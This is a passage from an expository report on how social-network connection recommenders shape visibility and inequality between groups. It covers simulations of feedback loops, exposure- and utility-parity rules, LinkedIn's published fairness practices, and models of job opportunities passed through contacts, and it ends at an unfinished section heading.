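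Suppose, generously, that an accepted suggestion has as much effect as a Black roommate had at Berea, adding an average of 0.4 friends from the other group. If users accept one suggestion in twenty, a platform would have to make about 50 suggestions to produce one additional friend from the other group. A platform can easily make that many, and it can suggest the same person to thousands of users, whereas Berea could assign each student to only one room. But each member of a small group still has limited time for new friends, however many people see their profile.

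Users who accept cross-group suggestions also differ from those who ignore them. At Duke, before random assignment became compulsory, the reported share of friends from other groups was about 19 percentage points higher among white students who chose a roommate of another race than among those who chose a white roommate. Under compulsory assignment, the gap was 12 points. A platform could exaggerate the effect of its suggestions in the same way if it compared users who accepted them with users who didn't.

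The Danish social groups suggest that platforms could do better by introducing newcomers to a small mixed group with a shared activity than by showing users one stranger at a time. Each person would then meet several others who are also meeting one another. But without the regular meetings and the weekend trip, an online group might work no better than the Danish classrooms. The platform would also need to track whether members keep talking, since the Danish students remained friends on Facebook long after the effect on their meetings had disappeared.

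## Which groups gain visibility when recommendations learn from their own results?

A platform keeps making suggestions for as long as people use it, whereas a university assigns a room once. Each new list of suggestions depends on ties that earlier lists helped create. If one group starts with fewer connections than another, this feedback loop could widen or narrow that gap.

Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, simulated the loop on data from Tuenti, a social network that was once popular in Spain. Their sample has 500,000 users and 2.8 million ties, each of which means that one user posted on another's wall. They split users by age, with 16 as the cut-off, and treated the smaller group, 30% of users, as the minority. The simulation runs for 20 rounds, and each round has five steps:

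1. The recommender ranks friends of friends for a random fifth of users.
2. It shows each of these users the top three.
3. Each user accepts one suggestion on average, and the rejected ones never appear again.
4. The simulation adds the accepted ties to the network.
5. The recommender learns from the enlarged network and ranks people again.

Repeated recommendations widen a gap between groups only if the group that is behind gets less than its current share of new ties. In the invented population of 70 blue and 30 green people, green people have 22.5% of all connections, and they would stay at 22.5% if they received that share of the new ties in every round. Short lists can reduce their share of new ties, because someone with slightly more mutual contacts takes the last place and the runner-up gets nothing. Users' own preferences can also reduce it.

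### An algorithmic glass ceiling

Ana-Andreea Stoica, Christopher Riederer and Augustin Chaintreau introduced the term "algorithmic glass ceiling" in 2018. A glass ceiling exists when one group is less likely to advance, relevant qualities do not explain the difference, and the gap grows towards the top. The researchers argued that recommenders can strengthen a glass ceiling without using anyone's gender or ethnicity.

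They collected likes and comments among about 550,000 Instagram users before the site began suggesting accounts, then calculated whom two common algorithms would have suggested. One scored people by their mutual contacts, and the other took two random steps through the network. Martineau (2018), in *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women*, an article from Columbia University, gives the results. Women were 54% of the sample and 48% of the users with at least ten likes or comments. They were only 36% of the users whom the first algorithm would have recommended at least ten times, and 30% for the second. (Martineau describes the last three figures as percentages of women, but the men's and women's figures for likes and comments add up to 100%, so they are almost certainly women's share of the users at each level.)

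These figures cover a single round of suggestions that no user saw, so they do not show a loop. Group size does not explain them, since women outnumbered men. The researchers pointed to a difference in homophily. Men were 1.2 times as likely to like or comment on men's photos as on women's, while women favoured other women by a factor of only 1.1. If everyone were equally active, this difference alone would leave women with about 53% of all likes and comments. Most of the gap among popular users must therefore come from small advantages that built up over time, or from something else. The Morning Paper's summary of the study, *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018), says the researchers checked that the difference in homophily did not depend on how much people posted. A reader objected there that the study seems to assume that men's and women's photos were equally appealing.

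In a model of how an advantage could build up, newcomers meet existing members at random or by copying one of someone else's ties. Copying favours popular people. Newcomers always accept members of their own group but accept others only with probability ρ. A recommender then suggests ties between people two steps apart, and users accept them by the same rule.

Suppose ρ is one half, 30% of people are green, and newcomers find half of their candidates at random and half by copying. Using average rates, we can calculate that green people receive about 23% of ties in the long run without a recommender, and about 18% if the recommender produces half of all new ties. The preference is applied repeatedly, because the two steps follow ties that people formed under it, and users then apply it again to the result. If ρ were 1, green people would receive 30% either way. *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness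 Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (2022), which studies fairness rules added to the loop, notes that the disadvantage also disappears at the opposite extreme, where nobody accepts the other group.

The gap is largest at the top. In this model, the number of people with k ties falls roughly as k^(−β), and β is higher for the minority. Therefore

green people per blue person, among those with k ties ∝ k^−(β green − β blue)

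If the exponents differ by 0.3, the ratio of green to blue people halves with every tenfold increase in popularity. If a recommender widens the difference to 0.6, the ratio falls by three quarters with each tenfold increase. *Diagnosing Algorithmic Inequality in Social Networks* (Stoica, 2023) presents a theorem that the recommender always widens this difference when both groups have the same ρ and 0 < ρ < 1.

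### When a minority gains

The advantage can reverse if the minority favours its own members more strongly than the majority does. This happened on Instagram, where men were the minority and gained visibility. Fabbri and colleagues found the same pattern when they altered the Tuenti network to vary the minority's size and both groups' homophily.

Simple arithmetic explains why. Let s be the minority's share of the population, w the share of its members' ties that stay within the group, and c the share of the majority's ties that go to the minority. If members of both groups make equally many ties, then

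minority's share of incoming ties = s × w + (1 − s) × c

When this share exceeds s, a recommender that follows existing ties initially favours the minority. The table applies the formula to four of the networks Fabbri and colleagues tested. The minority is homophilic in the first three, and its members prefer the majority in the last.

| Minority's share of population | Its ties that stay inside (w) | Majority's ties that go to it (c) | Its share of incoming ties | Its share of suggestions over 20 rounds |
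|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 14% | Above 10%, rising |
| 45% | 95% | 45% | 68% | Above 45%, rising |
| 30% | 90% | 10% | 34% | Above 30%, rising |
| 30% | 5% | 30% | 23% | Below 30%, falling slightly |

In the third network both groups favour their own, but the minority does so much more strongly. Its ties stay inside the group 60 percentage points more often than chance would produce, compared with 20 points for the majority. Because of this asymmetry, the network need not contradict Stoica's theorem.

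How fast the inequality grew depended on the algorithm. Under collaborative filtering, which predicts ties from patterns in who is connected to whom, unequal exposure rose quickly and then levelled off. Under SALSA, the random-walk method behind Twitter's "Who to Follow", it rose throughout. A method that uses mutual contacts but gives less weight to very popular ones had much less effect, as did recommending friends of friends at random.

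Fabbri and colleagues conclude that the minority's homophily determines how fast unequal exposure grows, while its size determines how large the inequality becomes. However, they reverse these roles when interpreting the relevant charts. Their tests on nine networks show that both factors matter, but it is unclear which one determines the speed and which the extent of the inequality.

They also found that users' behaviour mattered less than the algorithm and the starting network. Results were similar whether users always took the top suggestion, chose at random from the list, favoured higher-ranked suggestions, or did a mixture of these. But none of these rules lets users consider a person's group, so the finding is about users' attention to rank and is little evidence about their preferences for people. In the earlier friend-of-friend example, a threefold preference for one's own group was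 enough to turn a list with 14% cross-group suggestions into only 5% cross-group ties.

### The majority's preferences and the choice of algorithm

Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, ranked members of simulated 2,000-person networks using Twitter's method and PageRank, which gives a high score to people whose followers also have high scores. Their homophily scale runs from 0 to 1. At 0.5 people favor neither group, and at 0.8 they are four times as likely to follow someone from their own group as an equally popular member of the other.

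The majority's homophily best predicted how over- or under-represented the minority was under PageRank. It accounted for 61% of the predictive weight in a statistical model, compared with 31% for the minority's homophily and 8% for the minority's size. Minorities were usually under-represented at the top of the ranking when the majority favoured its own members and over-represented when the majority preferred the minority. Longer shortlists would not have helped much, because a group under-represented in the top 5% usually remained so until the list covered about 80% of the population.

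Espín-Noboa and colleagues suggest that a minority facing an inward-looking majority could improve its ranking by becoming even more inward-looking. This would make the group more visible but less integrated, so a platform that measured only visibility could count growing separation as progress.

These rankings were made only once. *Link recommendations* repeated the process for 30 rounds in networks of 1,000 people with about 30 ties each on average. In every round, each person followed the top suggestion and dropped one existing tie at random. The study measured visibility as the minority's share of the top 10% of people by PageRank.

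Three of its five algorithms follow paths through the network: Twitter's method, a personalised version of PageRank, and a count of two-step paths. The other two suggest people similar to the user. One picks people who follow the same accounts as the user. The other, Node2Vec, assigns people coordinates based on their surroundings in the network and picks those closest to the user.

The next table combines these results with those of Fabbri and colleagues, who measured the minority's share of suggestions instead of its share of top places.

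| Majority prefers | Minority prefers | Minority at the start | After repeated recommendations | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | Itself, equally strongly | Under-represented | Loses with path-based methods; can gain with similarity-based ones | *Link recommendations* |
| Itself | Itself, more strongly | Near or above its share | Gains | Both |
| Neither group | Itself | Above its share | Gains | Fabbri and colleagues |
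| Neither group | The majority | Below its share | Loses slightly | Fabbri and colleagues |
| Itself | The majority | Under-represented | Little change with path-based methods | *Link recommendations* |
| The minority | Itself | Over-represented | Little change with path-based methods; large loss when matching by shared follows | *Link recommendations* |
| The minority | The majority | Over-represented | Loses with all five methods | *Link recommendations* |

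A loss for the minority in the last two rows is not necessarily unfair, because it starts with more than its share of top places. Most groups that raise concerns about fairness are probably closer to the first or fifth row. In the first row, the similarity-based methods help the minority by adding ties among its own members, so its visibility again rises as the groups separate.

Node2Vec had the most balanced effects on visibility and was the only method that made popularity more equal. A chapter of Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), reprints the 2022 paper containing these results, so it does not independently confirm them.

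### Gains that go to a few people

A group can gain visibility even if most of its members do not. In Fabbri and colleagues' network with a 10% minority, the most popular 1% of minority members received more than three quarters of the minority's exposure after only five rounds. Even with the gentler method based on mutual contacts, a fifth of users consistently received about three quarters of the exposure. Follower numbers became more unequal within both groups, whichever one was gaining visibility.

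Chance can decide which creators gain visibility. Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, simulated a feed for 1,000 users who reacted at random to the posts they saw, so no post was better than another. When the feed ranked all posts by popularity, early reactions predicted later exposure almost perfectly. When it gave priority to popular posts from accounts that users followed, well-connected creators gained most.

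Collaborative filtering kept every creator visible in this simulation but concentrated exposure in Fabbri and colleagues' study. One possible reason is that posts disappeared from the feed after 36 hours, whereas ties in the Tuenti simulation were permanent. Morini and colleagues also kept the network fixed, so popularity could not bring anyone new followers.

### Telling feedback from preference

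If ties within groups increase after a platform introduces a recommender, the recommender may be responsible, or users may simply be acting on existing tendencies. Perez, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution*, separate the two with a model in which each interaction temporarily makes further interactions more likely. If each one triggers an average of r others, with r below 1, then

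long-run rate = baseline rate / (1 − r)

For example, suppose people start six interactions a day within groups and four across them, so that 60% are within groups. If r is 0.6 within groups and 0.4 across them, the long-run rates are 15 and 6.7 a day, and feedback raises the within-group share by nine percentage points, to 69%. Perez and colleagues call the baseline part choice homophily, but it can include constraints on whom people meet as well as their preferences.

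One study tested six link-prediction methods on simulated networks with three groups. Each method either kept its original training or was retrained on the changed network halfway through. The table shows the estimated share of interactions within groups.

| Method | Designed for fairness? | Trained once | Retrained halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | No | 75% | 80% |
| Node2Vec | No | 63% | 65% |
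| CrossWalk | Yes | 73% | 81% |
| UGE | Yes | 68% | 71% |
| DeBayes | Yes | 64% | 63% |
| FairDrop | Yes | 63% | 61% |

Perez and colleagues' figures only partly fit their conclusion that retraining amplifies homophily when a method has no fairness constraints. The largest increase in homophily came from CrossWalk, which is meant to be fair, while Node2Vec, which has no fairness constraint, ended up with more mixing than two of the four fair methods. Changes of one or two points are within the variation between runs. CrossWalk's increase appeared only when the method learned from its own results, so a test on a fixed network could have missed it.

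To estimate the feedback, the researchers assume that interactions between two groups affect only later interactions between the same two groups. This leaves out some effects of introductions, such as a green person's friendships with other green people making it easier for a blue friend to meet them. The method also cannot identify the source of feedback on a real platform, because people also return to recent contacts without a recommender. Perez and colleagues applied it to political posts on Twitter around the 2021 German election and found a peak in within-group interaction that July, but they do not claim to know the cause.

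### Networks that change only through recommendations

The main weakness of the simulations by Fabbri and colleagues and those in *Link recommendations* is that every new tie comes from the recommender. In the Tuenti simulation, the average user starts with 5.6 ties and gains four, so recommendations account for about 40% of the final network. In *Link recommendations*, someone with 30 ties would keep little more than a third of them after 30 rounds. On Twitter, by contrast, the launch of recommendations raised new follows by 22%, so most follows still came from elsewhere.

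Ties that people form on their own, or natural growth, could dilute the effect of recommendations. Suppose a minority receives 27% of these ties but only 20% of recommended ones. If a fifth of new ties come from recommendations, the minority's overall share is 25.6%. But recommendations can also change whom people later meet on their own. *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023), which includes natural growth, finds that this can make the effects persist after recommendations stop. Leaving out natural growth could therefore overstate or understate the effect.

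Neither simulation includes newcomers, so neither can show whether changing the first suggestions people receive would alter the feedback loop. Stoica and colleagues' model includes newcomers and natural growth, but its theorem concerns a recommender that never stops.

### When a language model recommends people

Two audits of language models that recommended people or their work did not find the same skew against minorities. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) asked three models to recommend academic papers. The recommended authors did not differ significantly in gender, race or country from authors in the real literature, so most were men. Two of the models recommended slightly fewer white authors than expected from the literature.

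*Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) randomly varied doctors' names, ratings, fees and other details. Ratings carried 38% of the weight in the language models' choices and fees 24%. Names that suggested a woman or a Hispanic, South Asian or Black doctor raised the chance of a recommendation by one to three percentage points compared with names that suggested a white man. This skew is small and runs opposite to the discrimination that similar studies have found among people. The result may not carry over to other tasks, because earlier audits cited in the paper found that language models reproduced human disparities in clinical care.

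Both audits measured single recommendations, not a feedback loop. A loop could still form if recommended papers gained citations, or recommended doctors gained patients and reviews, and later models learned from those results. A model that matched the existing shares of men and women would then preserve the imbalance.

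## Does equal exposure in recommendations equalise people's networks?

If unequal visibility feeds on itself, one obvious remedy is to show every group equally often. Parity of exposure requires members of each group to receive the same average exposure. For the list that one viewer sees, the rule is

average of e(d) over green people = average of e(d) over blue people

where e(d) = sum over places r of P(d, r) × v(r)

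Here P(d, r) is the chance that person d appears in place r, and v(r) is the attention place r attracts. Researchers often set v(r) to 1/log(r + 1), so second place gets 63% of the weight of first place and third place gets 50%. In the invented population of 70 blue and 30 green people, green people together must get 30% of the exposure.

This rule ignores how viewers respond. If a blue viewer accepts green people half as often as blue people, green people get 30% of the exposure on that viewer's list but only about 18% of the resulting ties. Basu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Fairness in Two-Sided Marketplaces*, proposed a rule that takes the response into account. Parity of utility multiplies each person's exposure by u(s, d), the value of showing person d to viewer s:

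average of u(s, d) × e(d) over green people = average of u(s, d) × e(d) over blue people

If u is the chance that the viewer accepts, the rule gives members of each group the same expected number of ties from recommendations. Green people would need 46% of the exposure on the blue viewer's list to get 30% of the ties.

### What both rules leave out

People gain ties by appearing in other people's lists and by choosing from their own, but both rules cover only the first. They also treat every tie as equally valuable. Because they compare group averages, a few popular green people could receive most of the green exposure.

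Neither rule closes an existing gap. If blue people have 34 connections on average and green people have 26, and everyone gains ten connections, the gap is still eight. Basu and colleagues' original version can give the leading group more. It adds up each group's utility over time, gives older lists less weight, and requires the two totals to rise by equal amounts. The leading group loses more through this discounting, so it must receive more new utility for its total to rise as much. Basu and colleagues note that a platform can change the target.

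The effect also depends on whether the rule applies to each list or to the platform's total. If every list must satisfy parity of exposure, both blue and green viewers see green people 30% of the time. If only the total counts, a platform could show blue viewers only blue people and green viewers only green people. As long as green people do 30% of the viewing, exposure per person is equal even though the groups never meet.

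### A simulation in which the gap keeps growing

Nil-Jana Akpinar and three co-authors who worked at LinkedIn tested both rules in *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*. They simulated 1,000 members, 65% in a majority and 35% in a minority, over 2,500 steps. At the start, majority members had about 34 connections on average, 30% more than minority members, who had about 26.

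Each member occasionally asks for suggestions and receives a list of 20 people. The chance that a suggestion leads to a tie depends on the size of the viewer's network, the number of contacts the two people share, and how similar they are. Network size and shared contacts each carry ten times the weight of similarity. The recommender scores people with the same formula, which does not include group membership.

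Without a fairness rule, the majority received 75.5% of the exposure, and its lead in average connections grew from 30% to 60%. Parity of exposure cut the majority's share of exposure to 66.3%, close to its share of the population. The gap in connections still widened, though more slowly. Minority members ended up with only 2.1 more connections on average than without the rule, while parity of utility gave them 2.6 more.

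One reason is that members with larger networks ask for suggestions more often in this simulation. Under the paper's formula, majority members ask about 10% more often at the start, and this difference grows as their lead grows. The other reason is that a list produces more ties when the viewer belongs to the majority. Majority viewers have larger networks, which makes them more likely to accept anyone, and they share more contacts with the people they see. Viewers are also more likely to accept majority members who appear in their lists, and parity of exposure does not offset this.

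Parity of utility solves only this last problem. Under that rule, the majority made up 65.4% of the people who gained a tie by being recommended, almost exactly its share of the population. But each tie also gives the viewer a connection, and the majority received 68.7% of new connections when both people are counted. The majority must therefore have made up about 72% of the viewers who gained ties. For its share of all new connections to match its share of the population, it would have to make up only about 58% of the recommended people who gained ties.

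Akpinar and colleagues report that the majority's share of all connections also rose under parity of utility. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures, because the majority began with about 71% of connections, and receiving 68.7% of new ones should have lowered its share. A possible explanation is that the 68.7% is an average over steps, and the majority may have received a larger share in later steps, when more connections formed. The absolute gap would grow whether or not the majority's share rose, because 68.7% is more than its share of the population.

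Several modelling choices affect the size of these results. A tie forms only if its probability, adjusted for the person's place in the list, exceeds one half, so a small difference in score can determine whether it forms. The recommended person cannot refuse the tie. As in the simulations of visibility, every new tie comes from the recommender and nobody joins the network. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that platforms should check the assumption about requests, because people with very large networks may stop looking for contacts and wait for invitations instead.

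### The same question in a simpler model

Akpinar and colleagues also analysed an urn model. In the textbook version, one draws a coloured ball from an urn and returns it with another of the same colour, so the more balls of one colour the urn holds, the faster that colour accumulates. In their version, the balls represent people's connections.

Newcomers arrive one at a time, and a share r of them belong to the minority. The platform suggests an existing member, chosen with probability proportional to their number of ties. The newcomer accepts with probability p if the two belong to the same group and 1 − p otherwise. If the newcomer refuses, the platform makes another suggestion, and this repeats until the newcomer has exactly one tie.

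Parity of exposure changes how the platform picks people. It first chooses a group, taking the minority with probability r, and then chooses a member of that group in proportion to ties. Theorem 5.1 gives the result in the long run. When both groups have the same preference p, it can be written as

minority's share of connections = ½ × [r + r × A + (1 − r) × B]

A = rp / [rp + (1 − r)(1 − p)]

B = r(1 − p) / [r(1 − p) + (1 − r)p]

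The first r in the brackets is the share of ties that minority newcomers make. A is the share of minority newcomers who choose a minority member, and B is the share of majority newcomers who do so.

Suppose the minority is 35% of the population and p is 0.7 for both groups. Of every 100 people suggested to minority newcomers, 35 are minority members and 65 are majority members. The newcomers accept, on average, 24.5 of the minority members and 19.5 of the majority members, so A is 24.5 out of 44, or 55.7%. Majority newcomers accept 10.5 minority members and 45.5 majority members, so B is 18.8%. Minority members therefore make 35% of the ties but receive only 31.7%, which gives them 33.3% of all connections.

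Without the rule, suggestions follow existing connections, so the minority's share of connections replaces r in A and B. Solving the equation gives a share of 32.2%, compared with an equal share of 35%.

The next table shows the model's long-run calculations, not measurements from a real network. The last three rows show alternatives that would equalise the groups' average number of connections.

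| What the platform suggests | Minority's share of connections | Majority's lead in average connections | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in proportion to their ties (no rule) | 32.2% | 13% | 28% |
| 35% minority members (parity of exposure) | 33.3% | 8% | 28% |
| 39% minority members | 35% | None | 28% |
| 56% minority members to majority newcomers, 19% to minority newcomers | 35% | None | 46% |
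| Only members of the newcomer's own group | 35% | None | 0% |

Equal exposure closes less than half of the gap because both groups prefer their own members, and most newcomers who see a minority member belong to the majority. Raising the minority's share of suggestions from 35% to 39% would make up for this. Neither change increases integration much, which would be about 46% under random mixing.

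The fourth row has the same result as the rule in Theorem 5.2, under which every newcomer connects to a minority member with probability r, whatever their own group. Akpinar and colleagues mention the last row as a trivial solution that nobody would want.

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that the correction must change as the network changes. This is true of their rule because the rule filters people whom the platform has picked in proportion to their ties. If the platform instead set each group's share of suggestions directly, the fixed percentages in the table would work as long as users' preferences stayed the same.

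They also find that equal exposure equalises networks only under preferences that would lead to equal networks without any rule, such as when nobody has a preference between the groups. If the minority prefers its own members much more strongly than the majority does, the minority can end up with an advantage, as it can in simulations of visibility.

### Where the two models disagree

In the urn model, the starting gap does not last. Under parity of exposure, the difference between the minority's current share of connections and its long-run share halves each time the total number of connections doubles. Even with no rule, a majority's initial 30% lead would shrink to 13% if p were 0.7, whereas the same lead doubles in the simulation.

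In the urn model, popular people can appear in more suggestions, but each newcomer makes one tie and nobody asks for suggestions again. In the simulation, having more connections also makes people ask for suggestions more often and accept more of those they see, and the platform cannot prevent this by changing whom it shows. Results from both models suggest that equal exposure is not enough to equalise networks, but the finding that the gap keeps growing depends on how viewers behave in the simulation.

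### The rules LinkedIn has published

LinkedIn uses a different rule for the people it recommends. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) explain that the default for "People You May Know" is predictive parity, which means that two people with the same score should have the same real chance of success, whatever their groups. For the people viewing the suggestions, the company checks each group's quality of service against a minimum standard.

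In *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022) distinguish opportunity from outcome. LinkedIn controls the opportunity by deciding whom to recommend, but two members determine the outcome by deciding whether to connect. Yu and Saint-Jacques argue that a fairness measure should capture only the bias that the algorithm adds. Otherwise, an engineer might blame the algorithm for users' prejudices or for differences between groups that existed before anyone joined.

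Enforcing predictive parity, so that a given score means the same for men and women, can still change who appears in recommendations. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues examined "People Also Viewed", a list of profiles related to the one on screen, and found that women formed more connections than men with the same score, so the model was underestimating how likely women were to connect. Adding other information about members barely helped, and the best method that did not use gender reduced the gap only from 13.3% to 10.7%. Correcting the scores separately for men and women eliminated the gap in tests on past data.

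In a live trial, the correction raised clicks and other actions on recommended profiles by 2%. LinkedIn also checked whether the extra exposure brought women unwanted attention. Women accepted 23.4% of connection requests, up from 20.3%, and reported slightly fewer of them as unwanted, but they replied to slightly fewer messages.

However, predictive parity requires no correction if one group's scores are lower because viewers actually accept its members less often. This is the case in Akpinar and colleagues' simulation, where the recommender uses the same formula that determines which ties form. People with equal scores therefore have nearly equal chances of acceptance, which meets LinkedIn's rule almost by design, but the majority's lead still doubles.

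Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues accept that predictive parity may only preserve the status quo. They leave more equal outcomes to separate changes in the product. One such change would keep the usual ranking in 95% of sessions and use the other 5% to try recommending people who may be good matches but about whom the platform has too little data because it has never shown them. In their hypothetical example, the share of women among a researcher's suggestions rises from 25% to 35% as the system finds good matches it had missed. They give no results from a real trial.

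An earlier experiment did change LinkedIn's connection recommendations for real members. In *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems* (2020), Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues aimed to help people who seldom use the site. These people appear less often in the training data, so the feedback loop may disadvantage them.

They used a rule called equality of opportunity. It compares only candidates whom viewers would invite and requires their scores to have the same distribution in each group:

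P(score ≤ t | frequent user, would be invited) = P(score ≤ t | infrequent user, would be invited), for every t

To meet it, they replaced each person's score with a rank within their own group. An infrequent user who outscored 80% of the infrequent users whom viewers had invited now ranked equally with a frequent user who outscored 80% of the invited frequent users. They also adjusted for each person's place in the list.

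Infrequent users received 5.7% more invitations and accepted 4.9% more. Frequent users saw no statistically significant change in either. A stricter version, which also equalised the scores of people whom viewers did not invite, had about half the effect. The experiment shows that a platform can direct more invitations to less active members without a detectable loss to others. But the experiment compared groups by activity, so it does not show what would happen with groups defined by gender or ethnicity. Nandy and colleagues also report only on invitations, not on whether members' networks became more equal over time.

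### Correcting outcomes and requests

A rule about outcomes has to specify which differences are unfair. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) describes two rules for drivers on a ride-hailing service. One gives all drivers about the same total income over time, and the other gives them the same income per hour of active driving. A social network has a similar choice between equalising connections per member, which requires it to make up for the majority's more frequent requests, and equalising connections per request, which does not.

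The second option, dividing by the number of requests, seems reasonable when people differ only in how much they want to meet others. But in Akpinar and colleagues' simulation, majority members make more requests because they already have more connections, so dividing by requests would hide part of the advantage that the rule was supposed to correct.

A platform could instead act on the requesting side, for example by showing suggestions to minority members more often or by improving their lists. Basu and colleagues provide a formula for this that adjusts the next list to equalise the total value each group has received from its own lists. Because the formula uses group totals, a platform with groups of different sizes would first have to divide by the number of members. The platform may also have to give worse lists to the group that has received more value, which conflicts with the usual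 aim of giving every viewer the best list available.

Basu and colleagues thought large gaps on the viewers' side were unlikely, because recommenders are already designed to serve viewers well and companies have a commercial reason to fix poor service. In their own simulation, both groups got similar value from their lists, so they did not test the correction. Akpinar and colleagues got a different result by assuming that people with more connections ask more often and accept more. They call for measures on the requesting side but do not test any. LinkedIn's minimum standard would help if minority members' lists were poor, but it would allow a large gap between two groups that both met it.

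### Steering towards a long-run target

The rules so far mostly apply to one list at a time. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) propose treating fairness as a long-term goal, using the methods engineers use to keep a machine on course. The platform would measure how far it is from a target, adjust its recommendations and measure again.

Their simplest method raises the scores of a group that has fallen behind schedule:

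adjusted score = predicted relevance + gain × shortfall

The shortfall is the exposure the group should have received by now minus the exposure it has received, or zero if the group is on or ahead of schedule. The gain determines how strongly the system reacts to a shortfall. Suppose green people should receive 30 units of exposure over 100 lists but have received only 12 after the first 50. They should have received 15 by then, so the shortfall is 3. With a gain of 0.01, every green person's score rises by 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 on the next list.

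A target for the whole period is easier to meet than a rule for every list, because the platform can wait for viewers who are interested in the group. But this flexibility could harm integration, because the viewers most likely to accept recommendations of green people may themselves be green. The easiest way to meet an exposure target could then be to show green people mainly to one another. A platform that wants the groups to mix would also need a target for cross-group ties.

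Setting the target is a harder problem, which De Pasquale and colleagues write as

maximise the sum over time of γᵗ × U(state, policy), where next state = f(state, policy)

The state could be the share of each group that is still active, and the policy could be the exposure target. U combines usefulness and fairness, γ determines how much the future counts, and f describes how today's recommendations affect tomorrow's state. The platform may accept less relevant suggestions now if they keep a group active later.

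They illustrate the point with a platform that has 210 users and three creators. Two hundred users prefer the first creator, ten prefer the second, and the third appeals to almost nobody. If everyone sees only their favourite, the second creator gets less than 5% of the exposure. Creators tend to leave when they get less than 10%, so the second one probably quits. The best option available to the ten users then falls in value from 0.9 to 0.2.

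A minimum level of exposure for everyone would keep the second creator but also force the platform to promote the third. A minimum based on each creator's relevance to users would keep only the second. De Pasquale and colleagues do not conclude that the relevance-based rule is always better, since a creator with little audience today might improve with more exposure. They argue more generally that the right rule depends on how people respond to it.

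The paper is about creators and their content, and the content does not receive recommendations itself. On a social network, people both appear in recommendation lists and choose from them, so the state would have to include the connections they gain in each way. The target could then be the gap in average connections. In Akpinar and colleagues' simulation, the minority is 35% of the population but would need about 53% of new connections to close the initial gap by the time members had gained ten connections on average.

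The method also depends on knowing f, but De Pasquale and colleagues say that few validated models exist and that long-run data are hard to get. To use the method for connection recommendations, a platform would need to learn, among other things, whether people who gain connections go on to ask for more suggestions, as the simulation assumes.

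## Can introductions across groups reduce inequality of opportunity?

Equal exposure rules treat all ties as equally valuable, but a job seeker benefits more from a contact who hears about vacancies than from one who never does. Two groups could therefore have the same number of connections and very different job prospects. Introductions between the groups might narrow that difference, provided the better-placed people accept them.

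### Why contacts matter for jobs

*The Effects of Social Networks on Employment and Inequality* (Calvó-Armengol and Jackson, 2004) cites surveys in which workers had found more than half of their jobs through people they knew. In a commentary in *Science*, Wang and Uzzi (2022) write that contacts are the most likely route to a high-paying job, ahead of advertisements and direct applications.

Calvó-Armengol and Jackson calculate how much contacts reduce unemployment in a simple model. Each week, everyone has a 10% chance of hearing about a job, and employed people have a 1.5% chance of losing theirs. Unemployed people take any job they hear about, while employed people pass the news to an unemployed contact. Someone with no contacts is unemployed 13.2% of the time. One contact reduces this to 8.3%, and two contacts, in a ring of four people, reduce it to 6.3%. The first contact helps much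 more than the second, because a second source of news matters only when the first has none.

Contacts who are out of work have no job leads to spare, so people whose contacts are mostly unemployed have worse job prospects. These people would benefit most from meeting someone in a better position, but that person may have little reason to want the connection.

### Who gains from a tie?

*Inducing Efficient and Equitable Professional Networks Through Link Recommendations* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a model of two groups, neither of which prefers its own members. Everyone needs one opportunity, such as a job or a contract. People receive a random number of opportunities from outside the network, for example through family or education, and members of the privileged group tend to receive more.

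People choose their contacts before they know how many opportunities they will get. Anyone who receives more than one then passes the spare ones to randomly chosen contacts. A spare opportunity is wasted if the contact already has one. Each tie costs both people some time or effort, so it forms only if both expect to gain more than it costs. A recommendation removes the cost. A person's expected payoff is

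payoff = 1 − p₀ × (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … − cost × number of ties formed without a recommendation

Here p₀ is the chance of receiving nothing from outside, and each q is the chance that a particular contact passes on an opportunity. Contacts with many ties have a lower q because they divide their spare opportunities among more people.

Suppose the groups are equal in size. Privileged people receive 0, 1 or 2 opportunities with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and unprivileged people with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Without a network, 80% of privileged people and 40% of unprivileged people get an opportunity, a ratio of 2.0. Now suppose people can form ties, but a tie is worthwhile to someone only if it raises their chance of getting an opportunity by more than seven percentage points.

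| Possible tie | Gain to a privileged person | Gain to an unprivileged person | Does it form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two privileged people | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | – | Yes |
| One of each | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | No, the privileged person refuses |
| Two unprivileged people | – | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | No |

Only pairs of privileged people gain enough from a tie to justify its cost. Each forms just one, because a second would raise their chance of getting an opportunity by only about two percentage points. The first tie raises that chance to 88%, while unprivileged people stay at 40%, so the ratio between the groups grows from 2.0 to 2.2. Dwork and colleagues subtract the cost of ties before comparing the groups, and by that measure the ratio barely rises, to 2.03.

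The resulting network is completely segregated, even though nobody cares which group a contact belongs to. Privileged people turn down unprivileged people because unprivileged people have fewer opportunities to pass on. Dwork and colleagues describe this as a difference in leverage, since privileged people have more to offer and can hold out for contacts who offer as much in return. In a platform's logs, these refusals would look like choice homophily.

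The refused tie would have been the most valuable of the three. The two people would together gain 0.26 at a total cost of 0.14, compared with a joint gain of 0.16 for two privileged people. The unprivileged person's gain would be enough to cover both shares of the cost, but the model does not allow one person to bear both. Dwork and colleagues suggest that future models could let the person who proposes a tie bear its cost.

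### What free introductions change

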